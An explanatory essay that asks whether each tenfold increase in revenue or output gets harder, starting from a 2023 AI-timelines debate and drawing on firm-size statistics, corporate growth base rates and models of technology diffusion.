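# Does economic activity get harder to scale at each order of magnitude?

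## The claim, and what "harder" can mean

Companies, industries and economies differ so much in size that they are easiest to compare by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A business that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion a year has grown by two orders of magnitude, and so has an industry that grows from $100 billion to $10 trillion. Whether the second kind of growth is harder than the first matters to anyone who projects growth. A forecaster who plots a young industry's sales on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same height, and extends the line straight assumes that the next tenfold increase will come as readily as the last. People who argue over that assumption often mean different things by "harder".

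The question in its present form comes from a debate about AI timelines, the number of years until AI can do most human work. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and colleagues published *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Kokotajlo at OpenAI, and Erdil at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, but Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time until AI could take over 99% of fully remote jobs was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

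### The 2023 exchange

The remark about dollars came up while Cotra and Kokotajlo were debating how far GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was from a system that could do the job of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. Cotra thought the gap was about ten years of work, and Kokotajlo disagreed. Since 2020 Cotra had repeatedly overestimated how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value, and she took this as a reason for caution.

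Kokotajlo drew a different lesson from the same disappointment. He thought the models were already quite capable, and that the slow part was the tedious work of fixing flaws and finding products people wanted, which the participants call "schlep". He offered to bet that if AI progress stopped in late 2023 but people kept building applications with the existing models, AI would still produce orders of magnitude more economic value in 2030 than in 2023.

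The history of electricity gives this some support. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. Use of an invention can evidently keep growing for decades after it first works. But engineers improved generators, motors and transmission lines throughout those 38 years, so the case is a poor test of what happens when a technology spreads but does not improve.

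Erdil doubted that frozen AI could deliver even two orders of magnitude. Even if it did, he thought, that would not settle much, because it is easier for an industry to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion a year than from $100 billion to $10 trillion. He thought doubling the speed of AI research and development was a change like the second step, or a bigger one.

Kokotajlo immediately said, in effect, that he had made up his figure on the spot and that two orders of magnitude was perhaps closer to an upper limit. He also agreed that going from X to 10X is generally easier than going from 10X to 100X. But he rejected the comparison with research. He said that how hard it is to double the speed of AI progress depends on when one tries, and he thought it was easy in 2023.

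AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than Erdil expected, as he later acknowledged. But that growth cannot settle the bet, because the models also improved.

### Three claims, only one of them shared

The few lines that passed between Erdil and Kokotajlo contain three separate claims, and it is quite possible to hold one without the others.

The first claim is the general one, that larger steps are harder. Both men accepted it, and neither gave any evidence for it. Because they disagree about most other things, their agreement is slight evidence for the claim, but it may only mean that the claim sounds right. Kokotajlo's wording also sets no lower limit, so it would cover a new company's step from $100,000 to $1 million a year. At that stage the company is still looking for its first product that sells, and the next tenfold step might well be easier. A version restricted to large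 sizes is more plausible, and that is the version needed for Erdil's figures.

If every tenfold step were equally hard, then success at growing AI from $1 billion to $100 billion on frozen technology would be decent evidence that the next two orders of magnitude were within reach too. If Erdil is right that each step is harder than the last, that inference doesn't hold. Kokotajlo could be right about everything he said about apps and widgets, and we would still have learned little about the $10 trillion economy.

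Erdil also claims that doubling the speed of AI research matches the step from $100 billion to $10 trillion in yearly revenue. This is an odd comparison, because revenue is an amount of money per year, while a speed-up is a ratio between two speeds. It also sets a doubling, which is only about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, against a hundredfold increase. The claim could still be reasonable, since some twofold changes are very hard, but it needs a common scale of difficulty, and Erdil did not supply one.

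The most charitable reading of the claim is about ability. Elsewhere in Cotra and colleagues' dialogue, Erdil listed problems he expected AI systems to keep having in research: they might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complex code that ran too slowly, or lack a good sense of which research directions were promising. He had similar doubts about whether AI could take over jobs in general. If the same gaps keep AI from doubling the pace of research and from earning trillions, an AI that can do one can probably do the other, and the comparison makes sense.

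Kokotajlo's answer, which Cotra partly accepted, was that an AI company can put an AI engineer to work on its own code long before the wider economy can use one. The company doesn't have to make a polished product for outsiders, and the people who run into problems also know how to fix them. On this view, AI speeds up research well before it generates trillions of dollars, even if both depend on much the same abilities. But Cotra thought a large speed-up would be harder to achieve than Kokotajlo supposed. She expected a system that looked at first glance like an OpenAI engineer to deliver less than a tenfold gain until people had reorganized their work around it.

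The remaining claim, that the match changes with time, is Kokotajlo's own. His reasons were that many easy improvements had not yet been made and that there was an "overhang", which in this debate means room to train much larger models simply by spending more money on chips already for sale. He therefore thought a doubling of speed was easy in 2023. It would presumably be harder later, when the easy gains were gone.

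This applies the shared claim about larger steps to another setting. Kokotajlo thinks that early gains in research are easy and later ones are not, and that AI research was still near the easy end in 2023. So he and Erdil disagree less about whether difficulty rises than about how far it had already risen for AI research. That can be checked, because if a doubling was easy in late 2023, AI companies should have achieved one fairly soon afterwards.

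The two men were also describing different things. Erdil wrote about accelerating AI research and development, while Kokotajlo wrote about accelerating AI *progress*, which depends on the supply of computing power as well as on researchers. Kokotajlo pointed out that the kind of tenfold speed-up he had in mind would apply to algorithms, not to the supply of chips.

### Time, inputs and odds

"Harder" has at least three reasonable meanings here, and none of the participants chose between them.

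The simplest measure of difficulty is time. At a constant continuous growth rate *g*, the time it takes to grow tenfold, or the tenfold time, is ln(10)/*g*, about 2.3 divided by *g*. An economy that grows at 3% a year needs about 77 years to become ten times larger, and a company that doubles its sales every year needs about 3.3 years. The formula doesn't depend on the starting size, so every tenfold step takes equally long if the growth rate stays the same. Larger steps are harder in this sense if growth rates fall as size increases.

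It matters how fast growth rates fall with size. Suppose that growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power −*b*. Each tenfold step then takes 10 to the power *b* times as long as the one before it. With *b* = 0, all steps take the same time. With *b* = 0.3, each takes about twice as long as the last, a slowdown that a forecaster could easily miss over one or two steps. With *b* = 1, each takes ten times as long, as in a business that adds the same number of dollars every year. Erdil's remark is compatible with any value of *b* above zero, so someone who agrees that "larger is harder" could be accepting anything from a mild slowdown to something close to a standstill.

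Kokotajlo's bet sets a date, so it is most naturally read as a claim about time. Two orders of magnitude between the end of 2023 and the end of 2030 would mean a tenfold increase every three and a half years, or growth of about 93% a year. The participants in the dialogue of Cotra and colleagues also estimated when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177, which is 154 years later and implies about 51 years per order of magnitude, or average growth of roughly 4.6% a year. Kokotajlo expected the same thousandfold increase in the early 2030s or shortly after.

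Another measure is the inputs a step uses up, such as money, workers, machines and electricity. The input needed per added dollar of revenue is more informative than the total. The step from $1 billion to $10 billion adds $9 billion of yearly revenue and the next adds $90 billion, so the larger step would almost certainly need more of nearly everything. Larger steps are harder in an interesting sense only if the input per added dollar climbs, which would mean something is getting scarce.

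Cotra described such a case in training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Until then, companies had spent what she called chump change on them. She expected single runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years and progress to slow after that, because buyers at that scale can no longer order from existing stock. Further growth requires more data centres, then more chip factories, then more makers of chip-factory equipment.

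A quantity can keep doubling at a steady pace while each doubling requires more inputs, as long as somebody is willing to pay for them. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the familiar example. The doubling time stayed roughly constant for decades while the research effort behind each doubling grew. Kokotajlo used Moore's law in the dialogue to argue that the tendency of projects to run late is not enough reason to cut the slope of a well-established trend. That is a fair point about time, but it doesn't show that the later doublings were as easy as the early ones, or what happens when the effort can no longer grow.

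"Harder" can also mean lower odds, measured as the share of firms or technologies that reached a given size and went on to reach ten times that size. This comes closest to what an investor means by "hard". The measure needs a deadline, since a firm that has not yet grown tenfold may still do so, and it needs a fair number of cases. There are hardly any cases at the largest sizes. No company has ever taken in $10 trillion in a year, and there is only one world economy, so nobody can calculate the odds at the top of Erdil's range.

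An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A hundred firms in some industry reach $1 billion a year in revenue. Ten of them go on to reach $10 billion, and three of those ten reach $100 billion. Every successful step takes four years. A firm must invest $5 billion to reach $10 billion in revenue, and a further $50 billion to reach $100 billion.

| Measure | $1 billion to $10 billion | $10 billion to $100 billion | The larger step is |
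|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold time | 4 years | 4 years | equally hard |
| Total investment | $5 billion | $50 billion | ten times harder |
| Investment per dollar of yearly revenue added | $0.56 | $0.56 | equally hard |
| Odds of the next step | 10 in 100 | 3 in 10 | easier |

The last row can mislead because the ten firms that reached $10 billion are not a random draw from the original hundred. They probably have the best products and managers, which also help them at the next step. The odds can therefore improve with size even if the larger step is harder for any given firm. The same selection distorts the comparison of times, because the time taken to grow tenfold is measured only for firms that managed it.

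### What the dollars measure

Kokotajlo's bet was about the "economic value" that AI produces. Erdil answered in dollars per year without saying what the dollars measured, but later in the conversation he imagined individual AI companies with about $30 billion in annual revenue ten years on. So he most likely meant revenue, at least at the lower end, where $1 billion a year was about what a leading AI company sold in 2023. That reading fits the upper end less well.

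Revenue is what customers pay a seller. It is easy to observe, but adding up the revenue of several firms counts the same money more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding assistant. The seller pays $60 to an AI company to use its model, the AI company pays $40 to a data-centre operator, and the operator pays $10 for electricity. Revenue across the four firms comes to $210, although the customer spent only $100.

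Economists avoid the double counting by using value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for the goods and services it uses up. In the example, the four firms add $40, $20, $30 and $10, for a total of $100, assuming the electricity supplier buys nothing from other firms. The value added by all the world's producers sums to gross world product, the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. A share of the world economy therefore means value added divided by gross world product. Using an industry's total revenue instead of its value added overstates its share, by a factor of two in this example.

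Even value added for AI companies would not measure how much AI has enlarged the economy. If a business replaces a $1 million call centre with $1 million of AI services, AI revenue rises by $1 million, but total output does not rise until the former staff find other work. The split between new output and displaced spending hardly matters when AI revenue is $1 billion or even $100 billion a year, but it matters a lot at $10 trillion, because an industry of that size must either take over a great deal of existing spending or come with a much larger world economy.

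Benefit to users is another measure, and it can grow when revenue doesn't. A student who would have paid $200 a year for a chatbot but uses a free one gains $200 in value and adds nothing to anyone's revenue. If the price of a service falls by 90% and people use ten times as much of it, revenue stays the same but users are better off. Kokotajlo's phrase "economic value" could include these gains. If it does, he might win his bet even if revenue grows by much less than two orders of magnitude, and Erdil's figures would be evidence about a slightly different claim.

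Output statistics may not capture some of what people care about at all. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of advanced AI raising world GDP a hundredfold. It would be hard to tell from the GDP figure whether people had spread to the stars or could upload their brains. Similarly, a company's revenue in a given year is weak evidence of how quickly its laboratory is working.

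At market exchange rates, gross world product was a little over $100 trillion when the three debated and is about $120 trillion in 2026. (Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries gives a considerably larger total.) $1 billion is less than a hundred-thousandth of $120 trillion, $100 billion is less than a thousandth, and $10 trillion is about a twelfth. If the $10 trillion figure means value added, AI would be larger than any national economy except those of the United States and China. Another tenfold increase would bring it to $100 trillion, most of current world output.

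So the two halves of Erdil's comparison are the same length on a logarithmic scale but differ greatly in size relative to the world economy. An industry can grow from $1 billion to $100 billion with little effect on the rest of the world. Suppose AI revenue did so by the end of 2030, as in the stronger form of Kokotajlo's bet, and then continued to grow tenfold every three and a half years. It would pass $10 trillion at the end of 2037 and $1,000 trillion at the end of 2044, more than eight times the present output of the world. Expecting that pace to last, in inflation-adjusted dollars, means expecting the world economy to grow faster than it ever has. Kokotajlo did expect something like that, while Erdil's median scenario for the following decade had an AI industry that resembled the technology industry of 2023 and at most a mild acceleration of overall growth.

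## How firms grow, and how many reach the next tenfold

Firms offer the best evidence on the odds of a tenfold step, because there are millions of them and many have grown tenfold more than once. The oldest theory of firm growth also implies that every tenfold step is equally hard.

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's proportional growth does not depend on its size. A firm with $1 million in sales then has the same chance of growing by 20% next year as a firm with $1 billion, and the same chance of shrinking by 20%. Economists call this Gibrat's law. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behavior in economics*, write it as a formula:

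S(next year) = S(this year) × (1 + ε)

Here S is the firm's size and ε is a random number, drawn from the same distribution for every firm and independent of earlier years. If the formula is right, a $100 billion firm is as likely to grow tenfold within ten years as a $1 billion firm.

### From random growth to one in ten

If Gibrat's law alone governed growth, the gap between large and small firms should widen forever, as lucky firms keep pulling away from unlucky ones. But Amaral and colleagues found that the distribution of sales among publicly traded US manufacturers was nearly the same in every year between 1974 and 1993. They concluded that factors outside Gibrat's assumptions must matter, and pointed to the entry of new companies and the disappearance of old ones. A minimum size, below which no firm can survive, would also keep the distribution from spreading.

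Suppose, for example, that each possible firm size is twice the one before: $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and so on. Every year a firm has a one-in-three chance of doubling and a two-in-three chance of halving, so its expected size next year equals its present size. If a $1 million firm would have halved, it closes instead, and a new firm opens at $1 million.

The number of firms on each rung eventually settles at a level where as many firms climb from one rung to the next as fall back. Each year a third of the firms on the lower rung climb and two thirds of those on the upper rung fall, so the upper rung must hold half as many firms. The number of firms therefore halves with every doubling of size, and firms ten times as large are about a tenth as common.

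Economists call this pattern a power law. In its general form, the share of firms larger than S falls as S^(−*a*), where a higher *a* means fewer large firms. The ladder has *a* = 1, a special case called Zipf's law. The share of firms larger than 10S is proportional to (10S)^(−*a*), so dividing it by the share larger than S gives 10^(−*a*), the fraction of firms above S that are also above 10S. This fraction is one in ten if *a* is 1, and about 6% if *a* is 1.2. It doesn't depend on S, so difficulty, measured by these odds, is the same at every size.

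On the ladder, the same fraction is also roughly a single firm's chance of reaching a given multiple of its size before it closes. With zero expected growth, a firm's changes in size are like a series of fair bets. A gambler who makes fair bets until he is either broke or ten times richer has a one in ten chance of succeeding, whether he starts with $10 or $10,000. Likewise, a firm well above the bottom rung has about a one in eight chance of growing to eight times its size before it closes.

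### Counting American firms

Testing whether real firms follow the pattern requires data on small firms as well as large ones, but earlier studies included few small firms. Even Compustat, which gave one of these studies an unusually large sample, covers only publicly traded companies, of which there were just under 11,000 in 1997. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used 1997 Census data on about 5.5 million US firms. He estimated *a* at 1.008 when measuring size by employees and 1.039 by revenue. Both estimates are within the margin of error of 1, and they imply a 9.8% and a 9.1% chance of a tenfold step, respectively.

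A single fitted line can hide a bend among the largest firms, which are few. Axtell's counts by size class can reveal one. His size classes grow by factors of three, so two classes make a ninefold step, which is close enough to tenfold. If *a* were exactly 1, one in nine of the firms in each row of this table, or 11%, would also be in the next row.

| Employees (at least) | Number of firms | Share also in the next row |
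|---|---|---|
| 14 | 841,288 | 9.0% |
| 122 | 75,824 | 9.8% |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 11.4% |
| 9,842 | 842 | 6.4% |
| 88,574 | 54 | 0% |
| 797,162 | 0 | |

A firm's chance of reaching the next size hardly changes over the first three steps, which take it from 14 employees to nearly 10,000, but then it drops. At a rate of one in nine, six of the 54 largest firms would have had about 800,000 employees or more, but none did. If that rate still held, the probability of finding none would be less than 1 in 500.

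Revenue has a similar cut-off. Walmart and Amazon have the largest annual sales of any company so far, at roughly $700 billion each. Several dozen companies sell more than $100 billion a year. If one in ten of them reached the next tenfold, a few would sell more than $1 trillion, but none does. Many firms fall between $1 billion and $100 billion, the easier half of Erdil's comparison. In the range from $100 billion to $10 trillion, there are none above roughly $700 billion, which leaves more than half the range empty on a logarithmic scale. Data on firms therefore provide a lot of evidence about the first range but little about the second.

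*Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf* (2021), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that a lognormal curve fits confidential Census data better than a power law does, even among very large firms. On a lognormal curve, the logarithms of firm sizes form a bell shape, and the odds of reaching the next tenfold fall steadily as size rises. The paper's best fit combines a lognormal curve with a power law whose *a* is not 1, so the odds could level off at the top, but at some figure other than one in ten. Axtell's rule is a decent approximation over the middle of the range, but not good enough to extend past the largest firm.

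A more basic problem with reading these counts as odds is that they show how large firms are in one year, not how they reached that size. The table would look the same if every firm had started at its present size and never grown. Some firms do start large. Amaral and colleagues give the example of Lucent, the manufacturing business that the telephone company AT&T spun off.

A random-growth model can produce the right distribution of firm sizes and still get the histories of individual firms wrong. Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, found that firms in the Kesten process, a well-known model of this kind, fluctuate quite differently from real ones. To find out whether tenfold growth gets harder as firms get larger, one has to follow companies over time.

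### Large firms have fewer exceptional years

In *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (1996) studied all publicly traded US manufacturers between 1975 and 1991. They compared the yearly growth rates of companies with similar sales and found that the spread of these rates narrowed steadily with company size over seven orders of magnitude. In a follow-up, Amaral and colleagues found that the standard deviation of growth, a common measure of spread, fell as size to the power −0.20, so each tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 37%. Average growth showed no clear relation to size.

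Gibrat was therefore roughly right about average growth in this sample but wrong about its variation. One likely reason growth varies less among large firms is that they are more diversified, so a good year for one product can offset a bad year for another. If a firm were simply a bundle of independent divisions, a tenfold increase in size would cut the spread of growth rates by 68%. The actual reduction is much smaller, presumably because divisions share managers, money and customers, and so tend to do well or badly together.

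A narrower spread of growth rates leaves far fewer firms growing fast enough to reach the next tenfold quickly. Suppose that firms with $1 billion in sales have zero growth on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 30%. Amaral and colleagues found that growth rates follow a tent-shaped curve, with a sharp peak and straight sides on a logarithmic plot. On that curve, about 1 firm in 50 would double its sales in a given year. If the spread shrinks by 37% per order of magnitude, about 1 in 350 would do so at $10 billion and 1 in 7,000 at $100 billion. The real decline is probably less steep, since extreme growth rates were somewhat more common than the tent shape implies, but large jumps still get much rarer with size even when average growth stays the same.

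Other economists have disagreed about whether firms' average growth rate changes with size. According to the review by Amaral and colleagues, Evans and Hall each found that it fell slightly with size when they measured firms by employees, whereas Singh and Whittington found that it rose slightly when they used assets. Dunne and her co-authors found that it fell with size among single-site firms but rose modestly among multi-site firms, because larger multi-site firms failed less often. None of these effects is large, and their direction seems to depend on which firms one counts and whether one includes failures.

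### Growth rates by starting size

Investment researchers check forecasts against base rates, which show how often companies of a given size have grown at a given rate. In *The Base Rate Book*, a 2016 report for the bank Credit Suisse, Mauboussin sorted the world's 1,000 most valuable companies by sales and followed them over periods between 1950 and 2015. His figures exclude inflation. Growth of 25% a year for ten years multiplies sales by 9.3, so the last column below approximates the odds of tenfold growth within a decade.

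| Sales at the start (2015 dollars) | Median growth per year over ten years | Share that grew 25% a year or faster |
|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| $2 billion to $3 billion | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Over $25 billion | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Growing tenfold within ten years is clearly harder for larger companies. About 1 in 70 companies that started at around $1 billion did it, compared with about 1 in 300 that started between $12 billion and $25 billion, and practically none that started higher.

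The typical firm also grows more slowly as it gets larger. At the median growth rates in the table, a tenfold increase would take about 42 years from $1 billion and about 129 years from the top class. If $50 billion is a typical size for that class, each tenfold step takes about twice as long as the one before. That corresponds to *b* = 0.3 in the formula where growth is proportional to size to the power −*b*.

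The first row probably exaggerates the contrast. A company with sales under $325 million ranks among the 1,000 most valuable in the world only if investors already expect it to grow fast, and such companies often do grow fast. Comparisons from $1 billion upward are more reliable, although they may have a weaker form of the same bias.

Mauboussin also leaves out firms that disappeared before the ten years ended, and about half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing. Every figure in the last column therefore overstates a firm's chances. The omission shouldn't distort the comparison between sizes much if, as Amaral and colleagues found, large and small companies disappear at similar rates.

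In a broader sample, growth slows less evenly with size. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) uses companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole US stock market, from 1984 to 2020. Median ten-year growth, this time including inflation, was 7.8% a year for companies with less than $1 billion in sales and 5.6% for those with $1 billion to $5 billion. It barely changed across the full order of magnitude from $10 billion to $100 billion, staying between 3.6% and 3.9%, and was 2.2% above $100 billion. The 2.2% figure comes from only 236 ten-year periods, many of which overlap and belong to the same few companies.

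*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares OpenAI's revenue forecast with five-year sales growth among US public companies from 1950 to 2024. Sales must grow 58.5% a year to increase tenfold in five years. Among companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales, growth was between 55% and 60% a year in about one five-year period in a thousand. OpenAI was forecasting $200 billion in revenue for 2030, up from about $13 billion in 2025, or growth of 72.7% a year. In more than 16,400 five-year periods, no company that began with $6.5 billion or more had grown that fast.

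Some of the fast growth in this record comes from combining the sales of existing companies. In their May 2026 update, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan examined the 25 fastest cases among companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, and found that most had grown mainly by buying or merging with other companies. The internet provider America Online holds the record, at 103% a year from 1997 to 2001, because it merged with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own. Without mergers, the odds of a large step would be even lower.

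Some readers suggested comparing OpenAI only with software companies. Mauboussin and Callahan replied that no software company in the sample could have grown faster than the fastest company in the full sample. That is true, but fast growth could still be more common among software companies than elsewhere. In their data, software companies of this size grew more slowly on average than the full sample, 5.4% a year against 6.9%, but their growth rates varied more, so both booms and collapses were more common.

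Amazon's growth is a reason not to put too much weight on the absence of a precedent. The company had sales of $136 billion in 2016, and one analyst expected them to grow by 16% a year, to $517 billion in 2025. In Mauboussin's tables, no company with sales of $100 billion or more had grown that fast for that long. Amazon sold almost that much, $514 billion, in 2022, three years early. Mauboussin and Callahan explain that firms increasingly invest in software and other intangible assets, which cost little to copy, so the most successful firms can expand faster than companies that have to build factories. If they are right, the old base rates are somewhat too pessimistic about large firms, though AI companies may benefit less because they also need enormous data centres.

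### The few that went from $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* compared OpenAI with the fastest-growing companies of the previous fifty years. OpenAI had passed $1 billion in annual revenue in 2023 and was about to pass $10 billion in 2025. It projected at the time that revenue would reach $100 billion in 2028.

The step to $10 billion was very fast, but it had precedents. Epoch AI found four US companies that grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion within three years: the vaccine maker Moderna, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion.

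Seven US companies increased their annual revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance did it in five years, between 2019 and 2024.

The way firms were selected may partly explain why the larger step appears to take two or three times as long. Google took three years for one step and ten for the next, but it is in the first group because its early growth was extraordinary, and extraordinary growth seldom lasts, whatever the size of the firm. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. The children of very tall parents are, on average, closer to normal height than their parents, and a company picked for its three best years will usually grow more slowly afterward. Some of Google's slowdown would therefore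 have happened even if size made no difference.

Picking companies for a fast second step has the opposite effect and can make the larger step seem easier. Nvidia, for example, took well over a decade to grow from $1 billion to $10 billion but only eight years to reach $100 billion. Of the seven companies that made the step to $100 billion in ten years or less, only one was among the four that had reached $10 billion fastest, so early speed seems a poor guide to which firms complete the next step.

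Epoch AI also did not count the companies that reached $10 billion and then stayed there, so we cannot calculate odds from its seven successes. The researcher searched informally, questioning several AI models and checking some of the answers by hand, and excluded growth that came mainly from mergers, so a few cases may be missing.

Growth within a step can also be uneven. Most of Nvidia's eight-year rise came in two years near the end, when its revenue more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies with more than $10 billion in revenue that had doubled it in a single year: Gilead Sciences, after it introduced a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy, during a spike in gas prices. In both cases, revenue levelled off and then fell over the following two years. Such cases are rare, as one would expect if growth rates vary less among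 larger firms, but AI companies may soon add to them. Mauboussin and Callahan mention a report that Anthropic more than tripled its revenue run rate in the first months of 2026, to $30 billion.

Some evidence also suggests that the step to $100 billion has become easier. Six of the seven companies Epoch AI found reached that mark in the fifteen years before its search. Inflation and economic growth explain part of this, because $100 billion is a smaller share of the economy than it used to be.

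### Sales taken from rivals

A firm can grow tenfold without adding anything to total output. In the random-growth model, companies grow and shrink, and some become giants, but total sales stay the same because every gain has a matching loss elsewhere. Firms of every size can therefore have the same odds of growing tenfold even if the economy does not grow at all. Mergers show this more plainly. America Online's sales soared in 2001 because of a merger, but customers were not necessarily buying more internet access or more magazines.

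Erdil's figures were about an industry, and an industry can only partly grow this way. If OpenAI wins $10 billion of business from Anthropic, OpenAI grows but total AI revenue does not. The industry can still take sales from other industries. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to go after advertising and shopping revenue that now goes to Google, Amazon and Meta, and an AI industry with $100 billion in sales could get much of its growth that way. The record of individual firms is little help in judging how far this could take the industry towards $10 trillion, because no firm has sold even a tenth of that in a year.

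## How technologies spread, and where their growth slows

An industry can grow by taking sales from other industries, but it also grows when people start using something they never used before. Economists call this spread diffusion. Use usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Whether the next tenfold increase will be harder depends on how far along the curve the industry is, which is very hard to tell from the data during the first half of the rise.

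### A ceiling that hardly shows

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

dY/dt = rY(1 − Y/K)

Y is the quantity that grows, here an industry's yearly revenue, and dY/dt is the amount it gains per year. K is the ceiling, the size at which growth stops. The rate r is the continuous growth rate the industry would have without a ceiling. The last term, 1 − Y/K, is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. When revenue is 1% of the ceiling, this term is 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of r, although revenue then rises by more dollars per year than at any other time. At 90% of the ceiling, the growth rate is a tenth of r.

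The time the industry takes to grow from one size, Y₁, to another, Y₂, is

(1/r) × ln[Y₂(K − Y₁) / (Y₁(K − Y₂))]

In a hypothetical industry with r = 1.2, revenue at first slightly more than triples each year. The table shows how long each step takes under two ceilings.

| Step | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.93 years | 1.92 years |
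| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.00 years | 1.93 years |
| $100 billion to $900 billion | 3.66 years | 1.90 years |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | never | 2.00 years |

The two industries look the same over the first two steps. They reach $100 billion about a month apart, a gap far too small to detect in actual revenue figures, which are noisy. After that, one nearly stops growing while the other continues as before.

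On a logistic curve, then, the difficulty of a step depends on revenue as a share of the ceiling, not on the dollar amount itself. If the ceiling for AI revenue were $1 trillion, Erdil's larger step, from $100 billion to $10 trillion, would be impossible. If it were $100 trillion, the larger step would take 3.92 years at this value of r, and the smaller one 3.84. Someone who thinks the larger step is much harder is therefore making a claim about the size of the market.

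Early data cannot show where a technology's growth will level off. Wilson (2010), in *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, points out that a logistic curve cannot be told apart from an exponential one below half its ceiling. He accepted a fitted curve only if the technology had already reached 60% of its estimated ceiling. This rule is sensible for describing past growth, but it means the method gives a usable estimate of the ceiling only after the last tenfold increase is over.

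### Why later users come more slowly

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) made the logistic curve popular among economists. Hybrid seed gave American farmers higher yields from the 1930s on, but some states adopted it years before others. Griliches fitted a separate curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller farming districts. Each curve is defined by an origin (the date when hybrids began to spread), a slope and a ceiling. According to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, the curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation.

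In Iowa, hybrid corn went from 10% to 90% of corn land in about four years. Alabama started roughly a decade later and moved more slowly. Griliches traced the late starts to the seed companies, which had to breed suitable hybrids for each area and went first where they expected the most profit. How fast hybrids spread, and the share of land they eventually reached, depended at least partly on how much a farmer gained by switching. So the places with the most to gain adopted hybrids early, and the remaining market was less rewarding. Griliches (1960) later found similar S-curves for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

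Griliches's ceilings held up less well than his curves. When the economist Robert Dixon revisited the subject in 1980, hybrids had spread well past the ceilings Griliches had estimated for several states. Better seed is a likely reason, since it makes switching worthwhile on land where the first hybrids were barely profitable. The logistic curve doesn't account for such improvements. Griliches himself later remarked that time in his curves was essentially exogenous, meaning that use rises over time whatever happens to the product or its price.

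Profit is one reason for an S-shape and imitation is another. In 1969 Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, proposed a model in which people buy a new product either on their own initiative or because others already have it. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the yearly rate at which people who have not yet bought the product buy it unprompted, and q measures how much existing owners add to that rate. When p = 0, the equation becomes the logistic curve. Bass fitted his model to eleven household goods, including refrigerators, air conditioners and black-and-white televisions. In a later review of such studies, p averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. At those values, first purchases peak after about six years, when 46% of eventual buyers have bought, and then decline.

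An industry that sells something durable can therefore shrink while its product is still spreading, unless replacement sales fill the gap. Subscription revenue is less prone to this because it follows the number of users. Forecasting the next tenfold increase requires an estimate of the eventual number of buyers, but Bass's model, like the logistic, takes that number as given.

Later users may also have to change more about how they work. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) examines why American factories were so slow to electrify. In 1899, about two decades before electricity overtook steam, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little beyond a small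 saving in fuel.

The big gains came from putting a small motor on each machine. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines laid out in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest. This usually required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait until they wore out. David estimated that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

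Delays like this slow growth and spread it over more years, but a factory owner who waits fifteen years is still a future customer. In the logistic equation, the need for new buildings lowers the growth rate, r, and leaves the ceiling, K, unchanged. This gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that, in 2023, much of the value of existing AI was still to come.

Delays across countries have been even longer. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

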